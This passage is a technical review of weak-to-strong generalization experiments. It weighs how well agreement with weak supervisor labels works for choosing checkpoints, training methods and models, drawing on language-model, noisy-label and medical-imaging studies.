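They tested the rule on three datasets of molecular properties. The student was always MolBERT, a language model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were eight much smaller models.

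| Dataset | Supervisor error − misfit for the chosen student | Actual error of the chosen student | Lowest error of any student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule chose the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it chose the fourth best of the eight, whose error was 30% higher than the best student's, although better students still tended to have lower scores. The FreeSolv results also varied a lot across the three ways of splitting the data.

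The score was a poor estimate of the error itself. Under the theorem, it should be an upper limit on the error, but all 24 students had a higher average error than their score. Some scores were negative, which is impossible for an average squared error. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the error terms that appear when the student can't represent the truth exactly and has limited data.

The rule also requires correct labels to measure each supervisor's error. If the developer already measured that error when training the supervisor, and the new data are similar, the rule needs no further labels. Otherwise, the developer needs new correct labels and could use them to score the students directly.

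When all the students share a supervisor, its error cancels out and the rule becomes "choose the highest misfit". That would be a bad rule for early stopping because, in the gradient-flow example, misfit is highest before training starts, when the student has learned nothing. The theorem applies only to students that have fitted the weak labels as closely as their class allows, so it can't justify choosing a student just for disagreeing more with the supervisor.

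### Beyond squared error

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. This family includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the result also covers classifiers that output probabilities. For a convex class that contains the truth, they prove:

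student cross-entropy ≤ supervisor cross-entropy − KL(student, supervisor)

Both cross-entropies compare the model with the truth. The KL term is the misfit, and the student must be trained to minimize it with the student's own output as the first argument, whereas ordinary fine-tuning puts the supervisor's labels first.

Common classifiers don't form a convex class, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's representation. This adds an error term to the bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Xu and colleagues don't need a convex class that contains the truth, but their inequality holds for the average over many training runs, not for a particular student. A higher misfit also guarantees a larger gain only when an extra term in the inequality is small.

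Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their method with k = 100 on four language datasets. The supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model, and the students were the medium, large and extra-large versions. On all four datasets, test misfit rose with the student's size while test loss fell. Anyone choosing the student with the lowest misfit would therefore have picked the medium model every time, even though it had the highest loss.

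The gain was smaller than the theorem predicts, largely because the students couldn't represent the truth exactly. The theorem also gives no guarantee about accuracy, though larger students were at least as accurate as smaller ones on three of the four datasets. These students kept their pretrained representations fixed and used the reversed training objective, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

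## How much performance has the criterion cost in weak-to-strong experiments?

Only one weak-to-strong study appears to have measured the performance loss directly. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints by agreement with weak labels gave a median PGR about 10 percentage points lower than choosing them by ground truth. The difference was about 15 points when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

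### Three ways to choose a checkpoint

The comparison covers 22 language datasets and many supervisor-student pairings. For each pairing, the researchers calculated the PGR of three checkpoints: the last one, the one that best matched the held-out weak labels, and the one with the highest accuracy on the ground-truth test labels. They took the median for each kind of checkpoint.

Ground-truth stopping scored 15 points higher than the last checkpoint and 10 points higher than weak-label stopping. Weak-label stopping therefore beat the last checkpoint by about 5 points, roughly a third of the gain from ground-truth stopping.

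In the earlier SciQ example, with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the possible gain in accuracy was 28.7 points, so one point of PGR corresponds to 0.287 points of accuracy.

| How the developer chooses the checkpoint | Median PGR, compared with the last checkpoint | Accuracy, if the gap is 28.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last one | 0 | 0 |
| Highest agreement with weak labels | About +5 points | About +1.4 points |
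| Highest accuracy on ground truth | About +15 points | About +4.3 points |

At this gap, relying on weak labels lowers accuracy by about 2.9 points, or 29 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The conversion only shows the scale, because the SciQ figures come from different models.

A developer without correct labels can't use the rule in the last row. Of the other two rules, agreement was the better choice on these tasks. One likely reason is that the students trained for up to two epochs. On the second pass they could start to memorize individual labels, and measuring agreement on held-out data can detect this.

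### The cost grows with the gap

The 15-point difference between ground-truth and weak-label stopping applies to large gaps in pretraining compute between supervisor and student. The median difference over all pairs was 10 points, so the difference was probably less than 10 points for small compute gaps. Each point of PGR also corresponds to less accuracy when the supervisor is nearly as good as the student. With the better SciQ supervisor, which left an accuracy gap of only 9.6 points, even a 10-point loss of PGR would lower accuracy by about 1 point. At the 28.7-point gap, a 15-point loss would lower it by 4.3 points.

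The training curves for reward modeling suggest why the size gap between supervisor and student matters. When the two were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training, so the last checkpoint was the best and a selection rule could reduce accuracy only by picking too early a checkpoint. Only much larger students tended to peak early, so the choice of checkpoint mattered more for them.

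In reward modeling, ground-truth stopping raised PGR by about 5 points over the last checkpoint, a large relative improvement because students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without preference labels. This raised PGR by another 10 to 20 points, and the two methods together reached 30–40%.

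They did not report weak-label stopping for reward modeling, so we don't know how much performance it loses there compared with ground-truth stopping. The loss would be greater than the 5-point figure if agreement picked an early checkpoint that was worse than the last one.

### How reliable is the 10-point figure?

The figure probably overstates the performance loss somewhat, because ground-truth stopping used the same test labels to choose a checkpoint and to score it. Some checkpoints do well on a particular test set by luck, and choosing the highest score tends to favor them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may slightly inflate their best results. Weak-label stopping doesn't get the same advantage, because it chooses a checkpoint using one set of examples and is scored on another.

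*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this kind of inflation in ordinary fine-tuning, over 75 training runs. One selection rule gained 0.28 accuracy points on the half of the examples used for choosing but lost 0.03 points on the other half, so choosing and scoring on the same examples had inflated the result by 0.31 points. The same inflation would add about 1 point of PGR at the 28.7-point SciQ gap and about 3 points at the 9.6-point gap. It could explain part of the 10-point difference, though probably not most of it. A fairer test would choose checkpoints using a separate held-out set with correct labels.

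The figure is also harder to interpret because it is a difference between two medians, which can differ from the median difference across tasks. Suppose weak-label stopping gives PGRs of 20%, 30% and 70% on three tasks, and ground-truth stopping gives 25%, 60% and 70%. The medians are 30 points apart, but the gains on the three tasks are 5, 30 and 0 points, with a median of 5. The published figures don't show how often a developer would lose nothing or how large the worst losses were.

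Another limitation is that the models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

### A loss function that reduces the cost

Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the student trains. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student toward the weak label on every example. Their auxiliary confidence loss also pushes it toward its own current answer:

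loss = (1−α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and α is the weight given to the student's own hardened answer, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The cut-off is adjusted for each training batch so that exactly half the answers count as "yes", because the datasets have equal numbers of each answer. α starts at zero, so the student at first learns almost entirely from the weak labels. It then rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

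The formula is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. Suppose the correct answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8.

| Training method | Target for "yes" if the student answers "no" | Target for "yes" if the student answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

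A student that disagrees with the supervisor now gets a target that favors its own answer, so training no longer pushes it to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But if the student has already copied a mistake, training reinforces that mistake more strongly. The method therefore depends on the student having good answers of its own early in training. When every prompt contained the supervisor's answer, average PGR with this loss was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

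On those original tasks, the loss worked best when the gap between supervisor and student was largest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or reduced performance.

The loss also made weak-label stopping less harmful to performance. For large gaps, the advantage of ground-truth stopping fell from 15 points of PGR to about 5. A student that copies fewer errors loses less accuracy late in training, so keeping a late checkpoint matters less.

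Better stopping alone would not have matched the confidence loss. Even if the full 15-point advantage of ground-truth stopping applied to the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it would have raised ordinary fine-tuning from about 25% to 40%, half of what the confidence loss achieved.

### Would agreement have favored the confidence loss?

Burns and colleagues did not use held-out agreement to decide whether to adopt the loss, but a developer who did would probably have kept ordinary fine-tuning. As described earlier, the loss lowered agreement on test examples, mostly where the supervisor was wrong, and a validation set from the same data should show the same drop.

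On SciQ, choosing the student that agrees most with its supervisor could lose 15.8 points of accuracy. The supervisor's accuracy is 64.7% and the ceiling is 93.4%, so a student with a PGR of 25% has an accuracy of 71.9%, and one with a PGR of 80% has an accuracy of 87.7%. The better student must disagree with the supervisor on at least 23.0% of examples, so its agreement can't exceed 77.0%. The other student's agreement could be as high as 92.8%, and the criterion would always choose that student if its agreement were above 77.0%.

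The paper is somewhat unclear about which checkpoints these agreement figures describe. In an appendix, the researchers write that they used weak labels to stop their weak-to-strong runs on language tasks early, but when discussing agreement they describe the students as trained without early stopping. Either way, agreement was lower with the confidence loss.

A bias against this loss would not always lead to the wrong choice. Lang and colleagues also compared the loss with ordinary fine-tuning, using Qwen-14B as the student. Their training runs had a fixed length, so checkpoint selection did not affect the results.

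| Supervisor | Dataset | Accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy with the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 80.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 81.4% | 81.3% |

The loss helped in four of the six cases, by at most 4.3 points. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, it made the student less accurate than its supervisor. If it also lowered agreement there, a developer choosing by agreement would have been right to reject it. But agreement alone wouldn't distinguish that case from the SciQ one, where rejecting the loss would have been a mistake.

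### What EleutherAI's results show

EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training its students, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. A student that perfectly copied its supervisor would have had a PGR of 0. On four other datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, so there was no gap to measure. Students can still improve substantially on their supervisors when checkpoints are chosen this way.

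The results don't show how much the criterion reduced performance, because the team did not report how well the students would have performed with ground-truth early stopping. For example, a student with a PGR of 0.5 might have been the best checkpoint available, or an earlier checkpoint might have reached 0.7.

This was also a fairly easy test for the criterion. The standard setup already included the confidence loss, with α = 0.5, which reduced the performance lost to weak-label stopping in the OpenAI experiments. The student had only about 16 times as many parameters as the supervisor, or about 256 times the pretraining compute under EleutherAI's rough assumption that compute grows with the square of model size. The models in the OpenAI experiments spanned a factor of about ten million in compute, and the criterion reduced performance most where the gap between student and supervisor was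 large.

It's unclear how much the confidence loss helped at this smaller scale. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The team had expected this, because the loss also made little difference to models of similar size in the OpenAI results.

They also tried to limit copying by having each trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy of the model on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. The first students may have had little left to gain, or the new labels may have contained the same copied errors. The team concluded that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. They still argue that developers need a more reliable source of correct answers than ordinary human supervision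 to check whether a student has generalized as intended.

Goel and colleagues based their experiments on this setup, again with a confidence-weighted loss. Their supervisors had 1–3 billion parameters and the students 7–9 billion, so the gaps in size were even smaller.

### Newer experiments

A limited search found no weak-to-strong experiment from 2025 or 2026 that reports results for both weak-label and ground-truth selection. Some newer studies do show how far students trained on weak labels fall short of students trained on correct ones. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much a better choice of checkpoint could improve performance.

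Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained students on five multiple-choice datasets covering science and everyday social situations. The supervisors were small models with no extra training on these tasks. The average accuracies below are for the largest student in each of two model families.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student before training | Trained on weak labels | Trained on ground truth |
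|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% |

If training on ground truth gives the best result a student can reach, better checkpoint selection could add at most 1.0 point for Qwen3-14B and 6.5 points for OLMo2-13B. These limits include the shortfall from every cause, including wrong labels, so selection could account for much less. They are also approximate, because a student can occasionally do slightly better than one trained on ground truth.

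By the usual formula, both students have a high PGR, 0.97 for Qwen3-14B and 0.83 for OLMo2-13B. But their PGRs would have been 0.78 and 0.81 before any training, because they already knew far more than their supervisors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore instead divide the student's gain from training on weak labels by its gain from training on ground truth. This ratio is 87% for Qwen3-14B and only 12% for OLMo2-13B. A student can thus have a high PGR even when it gained very little from weak-label training, whether because of the training itself or a poor choice of checkpoint.

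Filtering the weak labels recovered most of the missing accuracy. A small network used the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of the supervisor's answers were correct, and the student trained only on the answers the network rated most likely to be correct. Trained this way, OLMo2-13B reached 80.9% accuracy. The network had to be trained on correct labels, though these came from a different dataset.

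Filtering creates its own selection problem, because someone has to choose how strict the filter should be. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a supervisor each math question ten times and kept the questions where it gave the same answer often enough. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one on MATH, a set of competition problems.

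| Share of the ten answers that had to match | Student's accuracy on 500 problems | Student's accuracy on the larger test set |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.2% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 16.8% |

On the larger test set, PGR was 99% with the loosest filter and 70% with the strictest. This 29-point gap is larger than the 10 to 15 point gap in the OpenAI stopping comparison. A stricter filter gave more accurate labels but removed many of the hard questions. Shi and colleagues found that the best setting varied between tasks, and they leave open how to choose it automatically. They did not test whether agreement with weak labels would have identified the best setting.

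Another high PGR came from selection on ground truth. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the AI agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' search needed 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 to reach a PGR of 0.97, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. This shows how much a search can gain with accurate feedback, but there was no matching search guided by weak labels, so it is unknown how much of the gain depended on the feedback being accurate.

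### A similar test with rule-based labels

The closest comparison outside weak-to-strong research gives a more pessimistic result. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied eight English text datasets, with tasks such as sorting news articles by topic and finding names in sentences. The weak labels came from sources such as keyword rules, and the student was RoBERTa-base, a small pretrained language model. The paper tested five training methods, from ordinary fine-tuning to methods designed for noisy labels.

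One study tested five methods of training on weak labels and compared three ways of choosing the training settings, including when to stop. The settings were chosen using correct validation labels, using validation labels from the same weak sources as the training data, or at random. With correct validation labels, all five methods produced models that outperformed the weak labels they were trained on. The models chosen with weak validation labels barely outperformed those labels, and were no better than models with random settings.

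On average, the criterion captured almost none of the available gain, compared with about a third in the OpenAI experiments, possibly because simple rules make predictable mistakes that a student can easily copy. Sampling error may also have contributed on the smallest datasets, one of which had only 178 validation examples. But other datasets had thousands, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole result.

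In most cases, the developer needed only a handful of correct labels per class to choose a model that beat the weak labels, and the benefit usually leveled off at around 30 per class. However, Zhu and colleagues found that training on the correct labels was often better than using them for selection. On most of the datasets, a model fine-tuned on more than about 10 correct examples per class could beat models trained on thousands of weak labels.

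## Is comparing training methods riskier than choosing a stopping point?

Choosing a training method by agreement is probably riskier than choosing a stopping point, but no study found so far compares the two directly. On yes/no tasks, agreement ranks two students correctly only if they differ more on the examples the supervisor gets right than on those it gets wrong. Checkpoints from one run often gain and lose the same skills together. If a student improves evenly on both groups of examples, its agreement rises along with its accuracy, as long as the supervisor is right more than half the time.

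Compared with another method, one designed to resist label errors might lose 10 of the supervisor's correct answers on 1,000 examples but correct 60 more of the supervisor's mistakes. Its accuracy would be 5 points higher, but its agreement with the supervisor would be 7 points lower.

This is only a hypothesis, and its obvious weakness is that a single run can make the same trade in reverse. Late in training, the student can learn to imitate the supervisor and stop overriding it in cases where the student had been right to. The risk of choosing a stopping point by agreement therefore depends on the supervisor's mistakes as well as on the candidates.

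### Stopping points in medical imaging

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* provides stopping results for image classifiers trained on seven medical datasets, using ordinary cross-entropy and ten methods for learning from noisy labels. The losses below are the approximate differences in test accuracy, in percentage points, between the best epoch and the one that best matched the noisy validation labels. Each average covers all the methods and datasets in its row.

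| Label errors | Datasets | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% of labels | 1 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Random, 50% | 1 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Dependent on the image, 20% | 4 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Dependent on the image, 50% | 4 | 2.9 | 17.4 |
| Real annotation errors | 3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |

The researchers also tried a 90% error rate, but no method exceeded 33% accuracy at any epoch, so there was no good checkpoint to find.

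These losses overstate the bias from noisy labels. As in the OpenAI comparison, the researchers picked the best epoch using the test set, and they did not report how well a clean validation set would have done. The average loss was still 2.5 points when the label errors were random, even though a student can't learn to predict such errors and the dataset had about 10,000 validation images. This roughly indicates the size of the overstatement, since much of that loss might have occurred with correct validation labels too. A few of the published figures are also inconsistent. In one case the chosen epoch has an accuracy of 90.5% and the "best" epoch only 85.0%, which is impossible if both figures come from the same runs.

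The image-dependent errors were milder than those of a real weak supervisor. The researchers trained a classifier on correct labels and used its probabilities to decide which wrong label an image might get, but they chose which images to mislabel at random. A student could therefore learn the likely confusions but not which images had wrong labels. At an error rate of 20%, the correct label had an 80% chance of appearing and the wrong ones shared the other 20%. At 50%, a single wrong label could be almost as likely as the correct one, so agreement did little to favor the right answer. This may be why the average loss rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points.

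With real label errors, the average loss was 4.5 points on DRTiD, a set of eye photographs with noisy labels from community health workers and correct labels from experts. It was 4.3 points on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports, and 1.7 points on Kaggle DR+, another set of eye photographs. The DRTiD figure partly reflects a small validation set of 400 images. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of those images, chance could easily shift the gap in their agreement with the noisy labels by 1 or 2 points.

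Using noisy labels to choose when to stop was still often much better than training to the end. With ordinary cross-entropy and 50% random errors, the chosen epoch reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 52.3% over the last few epochs. The benefit was less reliable with real errors. Across the 33 combinations of method and dataset, the chosen epoch beat the last few by an average of 2.6 points but was worse in 13 of them.

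The same results show that a poor choice of method could hurt performance more than a poor choice of epoch. On DRTiD, the checkpoints chosen using noisy labels ranged from 36.9% accuracy for the worst method to 59.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. The range was 16 points on Kaggle DR+ and 12 on CheXpert. But the published tables don't give the noisy validation scores, so it's unclear whether choosing by agreement would have picked a good method.

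### Two methods that changed places

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) reports both scores for two training methods. The researchers used CIFAR10H, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with about 51 human labels per image, and made 40% of the training and validation labels wrong. One classifier used co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each picks examples for the other that are likely to have correct labels. The other used self-supervised learning, learning first from unlabeled images and then from the noisy labels.

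When the errors depended on the image, the self-supervised model matched 46.5% of the noisy labels and the co-teaching model matched 45.9%. Measured against the correct labels, the self-supervised model was 65.8% accurate and the co-teaching model was 69.9% accurate. A developer who chose by agreement with the noisy labels would have kept the worse model and lost about 4 points of accuracy. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because the validation set had 50,000 images and the scores varied by about 0.1 points when the researchers redrew the noisy labels.

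Agreement ranked the same two methods correctly when the errors were random. The straight-line formula for symmetric noise helps show what changed. It predicts each model's agreement from its accuracy, assuming the model has learned nothing about the errors.

| Label errors | Model | Accuracy | Agreement the formula predicts | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
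| Random | Self-supervised | 80.2% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Image-dependent | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 43.3% | 45.9% |
| Image-dependent | Self-supervised | 65.8% | 41.0% | 46.5% |

The formula is almost exact for random errors. For image-dependent errors, both models agreed with the labels more than the formula predicts, by 2.6 points for co-teaching and 5.5 points for the self-supervised model. The difference between those two amounts was enough to reverse the models' order.

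With ten classes, accuracy minus agreement equals the share of wrong labels multiplied by the difference between the override rate and the copying rate. Since 40% of the labels were wrong, the co-teaching model's override rate was 60 percentage points higher than its copying rate, and the self-supervised model's was 48 points higher.

The published figures don't give the retention rates, so several explanations fit. If both models retained 70% of the correct labels, the rest would work out as follows:

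| On the wrong labels | Co-teaching | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 70% | 59% |
| Copies the wrong label | 10% | 11% |
| Gives a different wrong answer | 20% | 29% |

In this scenario, the co-teaching model corrects far more of the supervisor's mistakes, but mostly ones where the self-supervised model gives a different wrong answer. Both models disagree with the supervisor in those cases, so the corrections don't affect which one agrees more. That depends only on the small difference in how often they copy the supervisor, which favors the worse model. Alternatively, the self-supervised model might have kept more of the correct labels and overridden even fewer of the wrong ones, which is the trade-off in the hypothesis.

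The experiment demonstrates that such reversals happen but doesn't estimate how common they are. It compares only one pair of models, and Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately gave the self-supervised model less regularization, meaning less pressure to keep its weights small. They expected this to hurt the model when errors depended on the image. The reversal may therefore come from that setting rather than from the difference between the two methods. A developer who used agreement to tune the same setting within one method could run into the same problem.

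The labels satisfied diagonal dominance in every experiment, so checking that condition would not have warned a developer about the reversal.

### How much does cleaning the labels help?

Bernhardt and colleagues then corrected part of the validation set. A self-supervised model ranked the images by how likely their labels were to be wrong, and simulated annotators relabeled the top 10% or 20%. The table shows the truly better model's lead, in percentage points, on each version of the labels. The self-supervised model was better when the label errors were random, and the co-teaching model was better when they depended on the image.

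| Label errors | No cleaning | 10% relabeled | 20% relabeled | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.74 | 4.08 | 4.89 | 6.84 |
| Image-dependent | −0.57 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 4.15 |

Relabeling 10% of the images removed the reversal, but the better model's lead of 0.07 points was within the variation between runs, so the models were effectively tied. With 20% relabeled, the better model was clearly ahead, though by only about a seventh of its true lead.

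The ranking was good at finding errors. With image-dependent errors, 86.8% of the first 5,000 images it flagged had wrong labels. But about 31% of the validation labels remained wrong, and these still favored the worse model.

Labeling a random sample correctly and ignoring the noisy labels would be a more efficient way to choose between two models. With 5,000 correctly labeled images, the expected lead would be the full 4.15 points, with a standard error of at most 1.1 points. Cleaning is more useful when a developer also wants a better dataset, which was the study's main aim.

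Cleaning can also miss the errors that matter most for imitation bias. The ranking prioritizes labels that conflict with the ranking model's predictions. If that model has learned to repeat a mistake, the wrong label looks correct and nobody reviews it. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors may go undetected. They recommend ranking with a model that is not also a candidate, and combining several different models to reduce shared biases.

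### When the candidates write the answer key

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, studied how to choose among finished models. They assembled 18 collections of image and text classifiers, each with 8 to 118 models, and developed a way to find the best model in a collection using few correct labels. They also tested whether noisy labels alone could identify the best model.

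The researchers made their noisy labels, which they call a noisy oracle, from the candidates' predictions. On tasks with few classes, they gave each example the label that most of the candidates predicted. On tasks with many classes, they drew a label at random in proportion to the candidates' votes. They then compared the accuracy of the model that best matched these labels with that of the truly best model. The noisy oracle led to a worse model in all 18 collections, with a loss of 0.96 to 15.93 points and a median of 3.7.

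| Collection | Number of models | Range of accuracy | Loss from using the noisy oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoContext (emotions in text) | 8 | 88–92% | 0.96 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 101 | 8–85% | 1.08 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 102 | 50–82% | 3.49 |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 109 | 14–87% | 5.22 |
| ImageNetV2 M-F (photographs) | 114 | 43–81% | 7.27 |
| Drift (gas sensor readings) | 9 | 25–60% | 13.78 |
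| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 87 | 41–88% | 15.93 |

A small loss doesn't always mean a good choice. The EmoContext models were all within about 4 points of each other, so a loss of 0.96 points was around a quarter of the most a developer could have lost. On QQP, a similar loss was a tiny fraction of the range. The number of candidates doesn't explain the pattern of losses, since one of the two largest came from a collection of only nine models. In the two collections with the largest losses, most models performed poorly, so the majority was often wrong.

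These results are limited evidence about weak supervisors because the labels came from a vote among the candidates. No candidate had trained on the noisy labels, so none had learned to imitate them. The losses came from mistakes the candidates already shared. If most candidates make the same mistake, it becomes the label, and any model that gets the example right is marked wrong. This gives a model that makes the usual mistakes an advantage over a better but less typical one.

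The candidates also affect each other's scores. Adding twenty close relatives of a mediocre model would shift the vote toward its answers and raise its score, even if the model and its competitors stayed the same. This matters in practice because some of the photograph collections included the same networks with different fine-tuning settings. A separate weak supervisor avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on which students a developer compares. Adding a candidate can then change the winner, but not the order of the others.

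Okanovic and colleagues' selection method has one setting, which controls how strongly each correct label changes the method's estimate of which model is best. They tuned this setting on the noisy oracle's labels and always came within 0.01 of the value that correct labels would have given, even though the noisy labels were not good enough to choose a model. The tuning probably worked because the setting depends mostly on how much the candidates disagree, which a developer can measure without knowing which candidates are right.

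### Labels from rules

Rule-generated labels are a harder test for choosing a stopping point. In the comparison described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that models chosen using weak validation labels were no better than models with random settings. Each choice covered both the training settings and the stopping time, so we can't tell from this result which of the two caused the problem, although it seems to support the idea that comparing configurations is risky.

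Their training curves suggest that stopping was at least part of the problem. Accuracy on correct labels peaked early, and the models then drifted toward the weak labels. Choosing a checkpoint by its agreement with held-out labels from the same rules would favor that drift. The hypothesis assumes that checkpoints from one run gain and lose the same skills together, which was no longer true once the drift began.

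Zhu and colleagues caution that most of their weak labels came from simple rules, and the results could also depend on other details of the setup. Zhang, Cai and colleagues argue in *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) that weak supervision is hard to benchmark because its performance varies with the data, the rules, and how developers combine the rules' labels and train the final model.

Automatic extraction from medical reports can also produce systematic errors. In one set of chest X-rays that Bernhardt and colleagues examined, software had labeled 808 images "pneumonia", but radiologists found signs consistent with pneumonia in only 367 of them. If the software makes such mistakes for particular kinds of patients or images, a student could learn the pattern. This may have contributed to the losses on CheXpert, though the benchmark didn't test for it.

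### How far does the hypothesis hold?

The decision-tree experiment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Noisy labels worked well for deciding when to stop training a neural network but poorly for choosing tree depth. This supports the hypothesis, although trees and neural networks differ in many other ways. The OpenAI experiments also suggest that comparing methods is riskier. For large gaps between student and supervisor, stopping by weak labels reduced PGR by about 15 points, but rejecting the confidence loss for its lower agreement with the supervisor could have reduced it by about 55 points in the most extreme pairing.

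The average losses in the other studies don't clearly differ. Choosing a stopping point lost about 3.5 points with real medical labels, and choosing among finished models lost a median of 3.7. These figures come from different tasks and different kinds of weak labels, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret.

The kind of mistake the weak supervisor makes appears to matter at least as much as whether the candidates are training methods or stopping points. Agreement ranked the same two methods correctly under random errors but reversed them under image-dependent ones. Using agreement to choose a stopping point also went from fairly safe to nearly useless as the errors became easier to learn. A developer who expects predictable mistakes shouldn't assume that agreement is reliable just because all the candidates come from one run.

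The two choices also affect each other. On CheXpert, the training method SCE reached 49.0% at its best epoch, and VolMinNet reached 39.4%. At the epochs chosen using noisy labels, SCE scored only 38.2%, while VolMinNet still scored 39.4%. The stopping rule reversed their ranking, so even a comparison using correct labels would then have favored VolMinNet, despite its lower peak.

The evidence is therefore stronger on how large the loss can be than on how often it occurs. Methods can differ by 10 or 20 points, while neighboring checkpoints differ by one or two, so a wrong choice between methods can lose more points. To find out whether wrong choices are also more common, researchers would need to save every checkpoint from several methods and score them on the same noisy labels and ground truth. They could then compare the loss from choosing within each run with the loss from choosing between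 runs.

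## Can the score be adjusted to penalize correct overrides less?

A developer can adjust the score to penalize correct overrides less, but under most adjustments a perfect copy of the supervisor still scores at or near the top. Scoring students against a second supervisor is more promising, but it works only if the two supervisors make mostly different mistakes. The results below come from simple algebra, not experiments, unless a paper is named.

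### Correcting for the supervisor's error rate

A developer who knows the supervisor's accuracy, a, can reverse the straight-line formula for random errors to estimate a student's accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (agreement − (1−a)) / (2a−1)

When a is above 0.5, this adjustment subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it can't change the students' ranking. In the 1,000-question example, the estimated accuracy is 162% for the imitator, 115% for the corrector and 100% for the perfect student. An estimate above 100% shows that the errors aren't random, but it doesn't show which student to keep.

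Correcting each class separately can change the order. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) show how in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They developed the method for training, but the same weights work on held-out labels. Suppose the supervisor turns a share p of the correct "yes" answers into "no" and a share q of the correct "no" answers into "yes". The developer then charges a student different amounts for the two kinds of disagreement:

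cost of disagreeing with a weak "yes" = (1 + p − q) / 2

cost of disagreeing with a weak "no" = (1 − p + q) / 2

If the supervisor's errors depend only on the correct answer, and p and q add up to less than 1, the expected penalty rises linearly with the student's true error rate. In the earlier example, student A agreed with the supervisor more than student B did but was 2.5 points less accurate. With that example's p of 0.2 and q of 0.3, the two penalties are 0.45 and 0.55, and each true error adds 0.25 to the expected penalty, whichever answer is correct. A's average penalty is 0.146 and B's is 0.140, so the developer picks B. When p and q are equal, both penalties are 0.5 and the score is equivalent to ordinary agreement.

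Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extend the correction to more than two classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Their method inverts a matrix that lists how often each class receives each label. They can estimate this matrix without correct labels by training a model on the noisy data, finding an example that certainly belongs to each class, and using the probabilities the model assigns to each label for that example. They found that estimating the matrix was the main obstacle to near-perfect results, and they warn that inverting it can be numerically unstable.

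The correction fails when the supervisor's mistakes depend on the input. On a yes/no task, a model that copies its supervisor perfectly never disagrees with it, so its penalty is zero whatever the weights are, which is lower than the perfect student's penalty of 0.1225 in the example above. Estimating the matrix can also fail. If the supervisor always gives the same label to the same input, a model that fits its labels well will be almost certain of that label. An estimate based on an example the supervisor labels correctly would then imply that the supervisor never mislabels that class.

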